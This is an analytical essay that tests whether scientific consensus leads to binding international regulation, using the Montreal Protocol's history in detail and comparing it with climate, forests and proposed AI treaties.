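# Do international scientific assessments lead to binding regulation? Ozone, climate, biodiversity and AI

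## The claim that regulation follows scientific consensus

In international scientific assessments, experts gather the existing research on a problem, judge the quality of the evidence and report the results to governments. Standing expert bodies now write such assessments on the ozone layer, the climate and biodiversity, and each of those subjects also has treaties. The best known body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), dates from 1988. In 2026 the United Nations started a panel of forty experts on artificial intelligence (AI).

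Many advocates of international rules for AI expect a treaty to follow once a panel of scientists agrees on the dangers and governments accept its findings. They usually cite the environmental treaties as precedent. The claim can be tested against the history of those treaties only once its meaning is clear, because people mean several different things by it, and by "panel" and "binding".

### A strong version and a weak one

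The strong version of the claim is that once scientists agree, and governments know that they agree, binding regulation follows sooner or later. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, by the sociologist Grundmann, quotes former US vice-president Al Gore saying something close to this. Gore said that more research would remove the remaining uncertainty about the climate and "build the broader and stronger political consensus" that action required. The weak version is only that states will not accept binding rules without scientific consensus, though they may refuse them even with it.

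If scientists have long agreed on a subject and states have still accepted no limits, that counts against the strong version of the claim, which holds that consensus leads to regulation. A treaty with real limits, signed while the science was still in dispute, counts against the weak version, which holds that regulation requires consensus first. Even the weak version is a claim about every case, so one clear exception is enough to reduce it to a rule of thumb.

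Writers on AI mostly keep to the weak version. Its best-known wording is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of an expert workshop. The paper calls shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, and says in the same sentence that such understanding does not guarantee cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and quotes the words "precondition for progress" without the caveat. It lists building scientific consensus as one of five processes that underpin such proposals, along with standards, auditing, verification and incentives. Its own proposed treaty would combine measures that states could adopt at once, without waiting for consensus, with a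 structure that could be revised in light of later research.

"Progress" here can mean the creation of a panel or a voluntary pledge, as well as binding limits. A reader who takes it to mean binding limits comes closer to accepting the strong version of the claim without any new evidence.

In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) claimed only that a panel modeled on the IPCC "could pave the way for further cooperation" if it succeeded. Their group included Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. They wanted the panel to avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority. Both people who hope for a regulator later and people who never want one could endorse their claim about cooperation.

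António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has described the relationship between science and AI regulation in several ways. In February 2026 he gave a weak version of the claim, saying "We need shared understandings to build effective guardrails" (UN News, 2026). In New Delhi the same month, he described understanding as a way to get from "rough measures" to guardrails that fit the risk, which implies that some rules come before the science (The Statesman, *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*, 2026). He told the first meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI that competing claims should give way to shared facts, and shared facts should lead to solutions (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). But when he presented the panel's preliminary report in July, he told governments, "Do not wait"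 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). In November he asked states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year and said that countries still needed, among other things, a shared understanding of those risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The science and the rules would have to develop at the same time to meet that deadline.

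### Panels of states and panels of scientists

An assessment body, or scientific panel, is a standing group of experts that reviews existing research for governments. *Origin and Design* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), a chapter on the beginnings of the IPCC, distinguishes two types by their members. The members of an intergovernmental panel are states, which nominate the scientists, while the members of other international panels are the scientists themselves.

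Scientists in the IPCC's working groups write a long report based on the published literature. Representatives of 195 governments then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues estimate that a full round takes five to seven years. The AI panels so far work differently. The British government commissioned an international report on AI safety in 2023 and gave full editorial control to its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Experts from thirty countries could comment and record dissent. The forty members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity.

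There are two accounts of how a panel influences a treaty, and they favour opposite designs. One holds that the findings persuade governments because politicians had no hand in them. De Pryck and Hulme cite the political scientists Peter Haas and Casey Stevens for the view that science gains influence as it gains autonomy from policy. The other holds that officials are persuaded by taking part in the assessment. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the UN climate convention, told the researcher Shardul Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental form had taught many government officials about the problem and made them readier to negotiate. If Ripert was right, some of the influence credited to the IPCC's text came from the process of approving it.

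Pouget and colleagues tended to agree with Ripert and advised the UN to involve member states in writing its AI reports, much as the IPCC does. The UN instead chose a panel of individuals, so the IPCC's record is an uncertain guide to what the UN panel can do. In a 2023 case study for INGSA, an international network for science advice to governments, Warren Pearce and Martin Mahony warned more generally that attempts to apply the IPCC model to other problems can go wrong without a close look at what the IPCC has done in climate science and politics.

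### Framework conventions, protocols and degrees of obligation

Environmental treaties are often made in two steps. A framework convention sets aims and procedures, and a later treaty under it, called a protocol, usually sets specific limits. Article 2 of the 1985 *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges states to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer but gives no figures. The Montreal Protocol added them two years later. AI already has a framework convention, adopted by the Council of Europe in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject.

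All of these texts bind the states that join them, so the statement that a panel "led to a binding treaty" leaves open the main question of what a state must do to comply.

The least demanding of the relevant duties is the duty to report. Article 12 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*) requires each party to submit an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and a general description of the steps it is taking. A state whose emissions double can still comply with that article, provided it reports the increase.

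Article 4.2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national contributions "that it intends to achieve", and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. Each state chooses its own target, and missing it is not in itself a breach. The lawyer Lavanya Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes these duties as "binding obligations of conduct", meaning that states must make the effort but are not legally bound to achieve the result.

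Whether a country has met a numerical limit depends on the result, not on its intentions. UNEP's *Article 2A* gives the Montreal Protocol's present rule for the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. Each party had to keep its yearly consumption to 25 per cent of its 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, apart from uses that the parties agreed were essential. A country that consumed 40,000 tonnes in 1986 could therefore consume 10,000 in 1994 and, exemptions aside, none in 1996. Developing countries had more time. A fully binding regime combines specific duties such as these with reporting and some response to breaches.

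How much scientific agreement a treaty needs probably depends on what it requires states to do. States can agree to report AI incidents while they disagree about how dangerous AI is, but to set a limit they have to agree on a number. Most of the AI treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate any model whose training took more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Even if scientists agreed that advanced AI is dangerous, negotiators could not work out from that alone where in that range to set the threshold.

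### The linear model and its critics

Both versions of the claim rest on what scholars call the linear model, the view that science is settled first and policy then follows from it. In Grundmann's account, basic research leads to applied knowledge about a specific problem, which then leads to a device or a decision. The model assumes that the knowledge is unambiguous, that people can apply it more or less directly, and that the outcome is useful. It also assumes that decision-makers change course when they get new information, or would do so without barriers such as ignorance and vested interests. This proviso makes the model hard to refute, because a believer can attribute every failure to act to a barrier.

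The critics, many of them from science and technology studies, object that science and politics cannot be separated in this way. They argue that scientific claims, political decisions and social order shape one another, a process they call co-production. An expert who advises on whether to restrict a chemical has to take a view on who carries the burden of proof and how much evidence of harm is enough, and measurement cannot settle either question. Grundmann argues that more knowledge widens the range of options and so also gives arguments to states that want to resist an agreement. He adds that belief in the linear model can itself delay action, because if action has to rest on certainty, any remaining doubt becomes a reason to put it off.

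*Examining Climate Policy-Making Through a Critical Model of Evidence Use* criticizes both the linear model and co-production, arguing that each makes assumptions about how sensitive decisions are to expertise. *One world or two?* (2017) sorts the literature by how closely it links science and policy, from work that treats them as separate spheres to work that treats them as tightly coupled.

The critics' description of how expert advice works is persuasive, but it does not show that panels make no difference. A panel whose judgements are partly political may still influence governments, perhaps more easily for that reason. Co-production, stated this broadly, also fits almost any course of events, so determining which of two possible histories took place requires narrower hypotheses.

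### Four relations, and how to tell them apart

A panel and a treaty on the same subject can be related in at least four ways. The panel may come first, with its reports leading states to change their positions and agree on a treaty. The treaty may also come first, when states accept a duty for other reasons and then ask scientists for help with it. When states adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C of warming. Few studies of how to limit warming to that level existed at the time, as Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist note in *Influence*, the last part of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC (2022). The panel and treaty may also develop together. Under *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties can revise their controls on the basis of regular assessments. Finally, the panel may substitute for a treaty, either because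 governments created it to delay rules or because its existence reduces the pressure on them to regulate.

Acceleration is the opposite of substitution. It occurs when a panel makes binding rules come sooner or go further than they otherwise would. It can happen under any of the other three relations, including the one in which the treaty came first.

Each relation predicts something different in the historical record.

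| Relation | Order of dates | Negotiators' testimony | States' positions after a report | Panel or treaty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel leads | Report precedes talks | Delegates name the report as a reason to negotiate | Reluctant states shift | Few treaties without a panel |
| Treaty leads | Parties commission the science | Delegates name trade, technology or public alarm | Little change; states had already decided | Treaties without an earlier panel |
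| Both grow together | Reports and decisions alternate | The same people work in both | Small shifts after each round | Neither lasts long alone |
| Panel substitutes | Panel appears as pressure for rules rises | Delegates offer study in place of limits | Findings firm up and positions stay put | Panels that go on for years with no treaty |

Testimony such as Ripert's is direct evidence, but people who spent years on a negotiation may overrate what went into it, and Ripert spoke only of willingness to negotiate. Documents from the time are safer evidence. A UNEP record of the ozone talks of the early 1980s shows that delegations were negotiating before they agreed about the science. Some stressed the need to resolve the scientific uncertainties, while others reported general acceptance that the threat was real and required specific measures. They also disagreed about whether to draft protocols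 at the same time as the framework convention.

If a reluctant state reverses its position after a report and nothing else has changed, the reversal is strong evidence that the report influenced it, but usually something else has changed too.

Cases of consensus without regulation, or regulation without consensus, are rarer but provide stronger evidence. Grundmann, drawing on the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, discusses forests. Governments agree that the world is losing forest at an unsustainable rate, but repeated negotiations have produced no binding agreement. An Intergovernmental Panel on Forests was set up, though it was more a forum for policy talks than an assessment body, and it was followed by a non-binding UN forum. This counts against the strong version of the claim. The weak version would still hold if Dimitrov is right that states lacked reliable knowledge of deforestation's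 effects across borders, so the facts they agreed on gave them no reason for a treaty. Grundmann doubts that better knowledge would have helped, because a country that regards its forests as a national resource, as Brazil's negotiator did, can also find research to support its position.

Dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but the weakest evidence that assessments lead to regulation. A familiar account of climate policy pairs each IPCC report with an agreement: the 1990 report with the climate convention of 1992, the 1995 report with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the report of 2013 and 2014 with the Paris Agreement. Lidskog and Sundqvist call this far too simple. One reason to doubt it is that the reports came five or six years apart, so any agreement in that period would have followed one of them fairly closely. A treaty signed on a random date would have come about three years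 after the latest report, on average. The actual gaps were one to two years, which is shorter than chance would suggest, but there are only three cases.

Governments may also commission a report because they already expect to negotiate a treaty, or a third factor may lead to both the report and the treaty. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* disputes the popular account of ozone, in which scientific certainty led to public demand, then to a treaty and finally to substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980, seven years before the Montreal Protocol. Conversely, a treaty that comes before any formal panel may still owe a great deal to individual scientists who argued for it in public.

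Agrawala has claimed that the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol would have been impossible without the IPCC. Other researchers reply that too many factors besides knowledge shape climate policy for anyone to separate cause from effect. Both sides agree on the dates but disagree about what governments would have done without the IPCC.

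## Ozone from 1974 to 1987: how the Montreal Protocol came about

Documents from the 1970s and 1980s show that the ozone treaty came before scientific certainty, contrary to the popular account. Scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, and twenty-four countries agreed to limit the gases in September 1987. In between, official estimates of the danger fell before rising again. When delegates signed the treaty, scientists still had no agreed explanation for the most alarming observation, the Antarctic ozone hole.

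### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere, in the stratosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and contributes to cataracts. CFCs reach that layer because almost nothing breaks them down lower in the atmosphere. Some last for more than 120 years, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1987) explained when it proposed rules to carry out the treaty. In the stratosphere, stronger radiation splits chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and the chlorine then reacts with ozone in two steps:

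Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which forms ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom. The chlorine atom can then break down another ozone molecule, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. Bromine from halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, also destroys ozone.

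CFCs rise slowly and last a long time, so they damage the ozone layer long after they are emitted. EPA estimated that the layer would need many decades, perhaps more than a century, to recover. If a government waited to act until ozone loss had been measured, the CFCs already in the atmosphere would cause further loss.

### The American aerosol ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, published the theory that chlorofluorocarbons deplete ozone in June 1974. They predicted the loss from known chemistry and other people's measurements, and had not measured any loss themselves. The theory reached a wide public only that September, through a conference of the American Chemical Society, according to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992).

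The United States then accounted for nearly half of world CFC use, much of it in spray cans. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) describes how American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, while a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". *Ozone Depletion Revisited* (1981) reports that the government relied heavily on the National Academy of Sciences to validate the theory and assess the harm to living things. The Academy's first findings appeared in 1976 and 1977. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, and in 1978 EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs as aerosol propellants except in essential uses. Aerosols had made up over half of American CFC consumption, and the ban reduced CFC use in aerosols by about 95 per cent.

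In this case a scientific assessment came before a binding rule, but only in one country and for a product that people could easily do without. The law allowed EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. EPA later pointed out that Congress had chosen this wording knowing that scientists were unsure whether any ozone was disappearing.

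### Lower estimates and a stalled negotiation

The remaining uses, mainly refrigeration, foam and solvents, were harder to replace. But the Academy had warned of substantial ozone loss in its reports of the late 1970s, and in October 1980 EPA announced that it was considering a freeze on production, with permits that companies could trade.

It did not go ahead, in part because the predicted danger was shrinking. Pielke (2026), in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, lists the Academy's estimates of ozone loss over about a century: 15 to 18 per cent in the 1976 report, 11 to 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1983. The atmosphere had turned out to be more complicated than the early models assumed, though nobody had refuted the basic chemistry. Carbon dioxide and methane were also increasing, and both tend to offset ozone loss from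 CFCs. Once modelers could include several gases together, they predicted a smaller net loss. World CFC use had also stopped growing for a while, partly because of a recession and partly because some other countries had reduced their use in aerosols.

By 1982, when UNEP opened negotiations on a treaty, members of the American delegation were saying that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they now knew. The next year, the United States began to support an international ban on CFC propellants. Estimates of ozone loss were then at their lowest, so new scientific alarm cannot explain the change. Sunstein links it to the arrival of William Ruckelshaus as head of the EPA. He also notes that the United States was asking other countries to adopt a rule whose costs it had already borne.

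The European Community refused. European governments regarded the evidence as speculative, and their publics took little interest. Their producers had also gained from the American ban, because Europe had overtaken the United States in CFC emissions. Britain, home of the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), earned foreign exchange from exporting CFCs. When American officials argued in 1985 that ozone concentrations might collapse suddenly, Europeans accused them of "scare-mongering".

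These talks produced the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. Governments agreed to cooperate in research and monitoring and left open the possibility of a protocol, but they could not agree on limits. At the time, official estimates of harm had been falling for years, and almost nobody outside a small group of British scientists knew about the ozone hole.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the hole in *Nature* in May 1985, two months after the signing in Vienna. Their ground-based instrument showed that ozone levels over Antarctica from September to November were about 40 per cent lower than in the late 1970s. No model had predicted a loss like this.

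In 1986, NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other bodies issued *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume review of what scientists knew about the ozone layer. Its findings, as EPA summarized them, were less dramatic than the news from Antarctica. Total ozone overhead had shown no statistically significant change between 1970 and 1983. Ozone at an altitude of about 40 kilometres had declined by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent a year during the 1970s, but increases near the ground had offset the loss. Concentrations of the two main CFCs in the air were rising by 5 per cent a year. The review concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would lead to large ozone losses.

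The word "growth" mattered because CFC production had begun to rise again after 1983, also at about 5 per cent a year. EPA ran one simplified model with different rates of growth in the use of the main CFCs. In that model, the world would lose 7 per cent of its ozone by 2075 if use grew by about 1.2 per cent a year, 40 per cent if it grew by 2.7 per cent, and more than half if it grew by 3.8 per cent. Much of the renewed concern thus came from combining a forecast of the market for refrigerators and foam with chemistry that scientists had understood in outline since 1974.

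Governments held workshops on costs and science in 1986. DuPont announced that year that it would support an international cap on CFC emissions. When formal talks resumed in December, the United States wanted eventual cuts of 95 per cent, with support from Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway. The European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, offered a freeze. The final conference opened in Montreal on 8 September 1987 with more than sixty countries present, and twenty-four signed the protocol on 16 September.

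The protocol set these limits for industrial countries:

| Starting | Five CFCs | Three halons |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1989 | Freeze at the 1986 level | No limit |
| About 1992 | Freeze continues | Freeze at the 1986 level |
| Mid-1993 | 80 per cent of the 1986 level | Freeze continues |
| Mid-1998 | 50 per cent of the 1986 level | Freeze continues |

The limits applied to each group as a whole, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could cut one CFC faster than another. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to reduce it. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. It would enter into force only after eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

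Negotiators settled on a 50 per cent cut as a compromise between the American demand and the European offer. Sunstein adds that the available evidence suggested a cut of that size would keep ozone loss very small.

### What scientists knew about the hole on the day of signing

In September 1987 scientists strongly suspected what was causing the hole but had no settled explanation. An expedition in 1986 had found chlorine monoxide over Antarctica at 20 to 50 times the levels measured elsewhere. This compound forms in the first of the two reactions above, so its abundance pointed to chlorine. Researchers did not yet know which reactions produced so much of it, how much winds and temperature contributed, or whether the same thing could happen outside Antarctica. NASA and other agencies were flying instruments through the hole as it formed in 1987, in the same season as the Montreal conference.

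Three months later, in its proposed rule of 14 December, EPA described the expedition and the first results of the flights but stated that the hole could not yet guide policy. For its calculations, the agency had "de facto assumed" that CFCs and halons did not contribute to the hole. It also set aside new reports that ozone had declined worldwide by several per cent, because scientists had not finished checking the satellite data. The official American case for the treaty therefore rested on projected losses and excluded the only large loss that anyone had observed.

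Some scientists were less cautious by then. In October 1987, Michael McElroy, a Harvard physicist, told a Senate hearing on the Antarctic expedition that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible. After EPA had announced its rule, the State Department sent a cable to make foreign governments aware of the findings and to invite interested parties to a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes.

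The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up to examine the data, reported in March 1988 that CFCs were the primary cause of the hole and that ozone had declined significantly worldwide. Sunstein includes this panel among the assessments that prepared the way for the Montreal negotiations, but it reported six months after the signing. It may have influenced the head of EPA, Lee Thomas, who in September 1988 called for a complete phase-out of CFCs. The Los Angeles Times, in *The Nation* (1988), described his call as a major change of policy. The following July, UNEP (1989) issued an international synthesis that again found strong evidence that man-made chlorine and bromine were mainly responsible for the hole. It also reported that ozone over part of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 3 to 5 per cent between 1969 and 1988.

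Whether Montreal is an exception to the rule that scientific consensus comes before regulation depends on what scientists had to agree about. By 1987 most researchers in the field accepted that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone and that unlimited growth in emissions would be dangerous. They did not agree on how much ozone would be lost, had not confirmed a global decline and could not yet explain the ozone hole. Pielke is right that governments acted amid serious scientific disagreement, and the dates support him most strongly on the aerosol ban and the Vienna Convention. But he tends to treat uncertainty about the amount of damage as uncertainty about whether CFCs were dangerous at all. Negotiators in 1987 had more agreement about the danger than his summary suggests.

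### The American estimates of costs and benefits

American officials could put a value on the danger even though scientists disagreed about its size. Reagan's administration was divided in the spring of 1987, with EPA wanting strict controls and the Office of Management and Budget doubting the need for them. On 15 May the President's Council of Economic Advisers proposed a paragraph on costs and benefits for the background paper that officials were preparing. According to *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans already alive or born by 2075. The Council valued those lives at $1,328 billion, or roughly $1.3 million each after discounting (giving future benefits less weight than present ones). The controls would cost no more than $13 billion, so the benefits would be about 100 times the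 costs. A further cut of 30 per cent would save another 78,700 lives, valued at $106 billion. Moore considered this step justified too, although its ratio of benefits to costs was much lower.

According to notes prepared for the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) discussion on 20 May, the costs of inaction were "potentially enormous". Sunstein quotes a senior participant who described the Council of Economic Advisers' study as a major break in the internal debate. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) also gives economic arguments a significant role in the US decision to lead the international effort.

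The better-known figures come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), dated eleven months after the Protocol was signed. They give, in billions of 1985 dollars, the benefits to Americans born before 2075 and the costs to the United States up to that year.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| CFCs cut by half | 3,488 | 13 | 3,475 |
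| CFCs cut by half, halons frozen (close to the protocol) | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same controls, in the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The last row matters most for the question of persuasion. If the United States had adopted the protocol's limits alone, it would still have gained about 65 dollars for each dollar spent. Sunstein, who takes these figures from the economist Scott Barrett, concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the effort to others.

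American controls alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. According to estimates Sunstein reports, the world would lose 15.7 per cent of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4 per cent with American controls alone and 1.9 per cent with the treaty. By 2100 the loss would be 50 per cent without controls and 49 per cent with American controls alone, because emissions from other countries would have continued to grow. With the treaty it would be 1.2 per cent. The large dollar benefit of unilateral action comes from protecting people who would live through the middle of the century, before that growth offset the American cuts.

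A short calculation indicates how much scientific agreement such a decision required. Suppose an official thought the models were probably wrong and that, if they were, controls would bring no benefit. With costs of $21 billion and possible benefits of $3,575 billion, the protocol would break even if the chance that the models were right was 0.6 per cent. For unilateral action, the chance would have to be about 1.5 per cent. These results depend on EPA's assumptions, above all its low discount rate of 2 per cent a year. At 6 per cent, the cancer deaths avoided were still worth about 12 times the costs, which raises the break-even chance to around 8 per cent. An official who reasoned this way needed only to think that the theory might be correct. The weak version of the claim about consensus, that states will not accept binding rules without it, therefore looks doubtful wherever controls cost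 this little relative to the possible harm.

These estimates do not fully explain the American position. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to "strongly endorse the United States' original position" of a freeze, a large cut and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Officials had therefore adopted that position before the economists' figures settled the argument over whether to keep it. The figures also do not explain why the two sides fought so hard over cuts, since the Europeans were offering a freeze, which EPA estimated would alone deliver about 93 per cent of the protocol's benefits.

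They also do not explain Europe's position. Skin cancer threatens fair-skinned people most, so Britain could expect much the same kind of benefit from regulation as the United States, yet its government resisted. Sunstein allows that the Europeans may have misjudged their own interests. If so, governments respond to someone's estimate of costs and benefits rather than to the costs and benefits themselves, and only some governments had made an estimate. The people who supplied the evidence could therefore have had considerable influence.

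### Experts, producers and substitutes

Haas attributes the treaty largely to an epistemic community, a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted CFCs regulated. His study of the ozone talks draws on UNEP and State Department files and more than thirty-five interviews. In his account, members of the network gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individuals and in some cases controlled the channels through which decisions passed. Haas argues that by influencing the United States and DuPont, they changed the circumstances that other governments and companies faced. A chart of the network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina and Rowland, McElroy at Harvard, Robert Watson at NASA and Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. It also includes two senior State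 Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick took part in the negotiations for the United States.

Haas's account fits the difference between Washington, where the network was strong, and London, where the government listened more to ICI. It fits the timing less well, because several of the scientists had been at work since the 1970s, yet American policy weakened in the early 1980s and recovered after a change of leadership at EPA. Including Benedick also makes the argument partly circular, since a network that includes the American negotiators was bound to influence American negotiating policy. A harder test is whether the scientists changed the minds of people who started outside the network.

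Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* describes DuPont's 1986 announcement as the event that broke the industry's united front against international controls. Falkner relates the change to growing scientific evidence, but also records a suspicion at the time that DuPont was using regulation to create a market for its substitutes. Both motives may have been present. DuPont also faced pressure from regulators at home that its foreign competitors largely did not. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA to force it to regulate, and the settlement required the agency to propose rules by December 1987 or explain why it would not. Undated American talking points published by the National Security Archive mention the prospect of "unilateral controls forced on us by Congress". An American producer therefore had good reason to prefer rules that also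 bound ICI and the French company Atochem.

Commercial interest explains the support for a treaty better than it explains its content. DuPont had asked for a cap on growth, but the protocol required a 50 percent cut. Atochem opposed the agreement until the negotiations ended, and ICI's position shaped the British government's. Producers' interests therefore differed by country and prospects, and those who preferred weak rules did not prevail.

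Pielke puts more weight on the substitutes. DuPont had identified the substitute HFC-134a by 1976 and patented its manufacturing process in 1980. By the time of the Montreal negotiations, it had filed more than twenty patents for alternatives, and its original CFC patents were due to expire. The prospect of replacements made agreement easier because environmental groups, governments and at least some of industry could want the same result. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who argued that companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and that many people would not support regulation without the promise of substitutes.

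In 1987, substitutes were still only a promise. Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s and revived the program only in 1986. As late as 1988, observers did not expect CFC producers to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, the year the protocol's first cut took effect. EPA calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions about industry, a two-year delay in substitutes would make even that cut difficult to achieve. The prospect of substitutes can therefore explain why negotiators thought a gradual reduction was possible, but not why they reached agreement in 1987 rather than 1982, since the patent was already two years old when the talks began. DuPont's research and the negotiations both resumed in 1986, and each probably encouraged the other.

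Litfin's explanation in *Ozone discourses* (1994) gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", who interpret scientific findings for policymakers. *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book on India Environment Portal, contrasts this with the idea of an epistemic community. Litfin argues that power and knowledge act on each other, and that the framing of a finding matters as much as the finding itself.

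Officials could draw different conclusions from the same EPA projections, depending on how far ahead they looked and how they measured the harm. In the agency's middle case, ozone loss reached 0.9 per cent in 2000, 3 per cent in 2020 and 40 per cent in 2075. A European official who looked fifteen years ahead could reasonably favor waiting for better evidence, while an American official who looked ninety years ahead and counted cancer deaths instead of percentages of ozone saw an emergency. The Americans and their allies also stressed that CFCs remain in the air for a century, so waiting would make later controls more expensive.

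Litfin's approach also suggests how the hole could affect the politics before anyone had explained it. Sunstein cites a study of British policy which found that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations. People who heard of a hole in the earth's protective shield could connect it with CFCs whether or not EPA did. The weakness of the argument is that framing alone does not show which side will win. It could also have helped opponents of regulation, who had used the falling estimates of 1979 to 1983 with some success.

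The record supports combining some of these explanations. The cost estimates and the pressure from Congress and the courts explain why the United States was willing to act, and the prospect of substitutes reduced American industry's resistance. Haas's network helps to explain how numbers from chemists' projections reached White House memoranda. The ozone hole made the problem more urgent for everyone at about the same time. None of this required scientists to agree on how much ozone the world would lose.

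### What the 1985 assessment plausibly changed

The NASA/WMO assessment reported no emergency, and its finding on total ozone was reassuring. Its influence probably came from giving all sides the same account of the science. In earlier talks, American officials had relied on reports from their own National Academy, but the estimates in them kept changing and Europeans could dismiss the reports as American. After 1986, a government that wanted to dispute the danger had to argue against a review published by both NASA and the WMO.

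EPA also relied on the review in its calculations, both for measurements of trace gases and for the judgement that atmospheric models were the best available tools for predicting ozone, although they had missed the Antarctic hole. EPA used such models to project ozone losses, and used those losses to project cancers. Preventing these cancers accounted for nearly all of the benefits in the American estimates. In 1987 UNEP held a meeting to compare what different models predicted under different controls. EPA's simplified model predicted somewhat smaller losses than the others, which made it harder to accuse the Americans of exaggerating.

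The European Community rejected new regulation in 1985 but was offering a freeze by 1987. This shift counts in the assessment's favor if the test is whether reluctant states change position after a report. But the discovery of the ozone hole, the return of growth in CFC production and DuPont's change of position all fell within the same two years, so the shift is weak evidence for the influence of any one of them. The United States was pressing for controls before the assessment appeared.

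Some limit on CFCs would probably have followed without the assessment, because American law was pushing EPA towards a decision and American producers wanted their competitors under the same rules. The assessment probably had more effect on how far the treaty went. In 1987 neither side could point to a measured global loss of ozone, so the case for cutting CFCs rather than freezing them depended on projections. EPA later estimated that a freeze would still leave a loss of about 8 per cent of the ozone layer by the end of the twenty-first century, compared with about 1 per cent under the strictest option it considered. Negotiators who distrusted the models had little reason to accept deeper cuts, and the assessment gave them grounds to trust the models.

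## Ozone since 1988: assessment panels inside a binding treaty

The limits that governments agreed to in Montreal in 1987 would only have halved industrial countries' use of CFCs by the end of the century. By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. They did this by repeatedly tightening the limits, under a procedure in the original treaty.

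### Article 6 and its panels

Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review the control measures in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. Governments that disagreed in 1987 about how far to cut could therefore sign knowing they would return to the question within three years.

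The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1988 to set up four panels, and a merger in 1990 left three, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panel Overview*. The Scientific Assessment Panel draws on hundreds of atmospheric scientists and reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers how ozone loss harms people and other living things. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies what could replace the controlled chemicals, how soon and at what cost.

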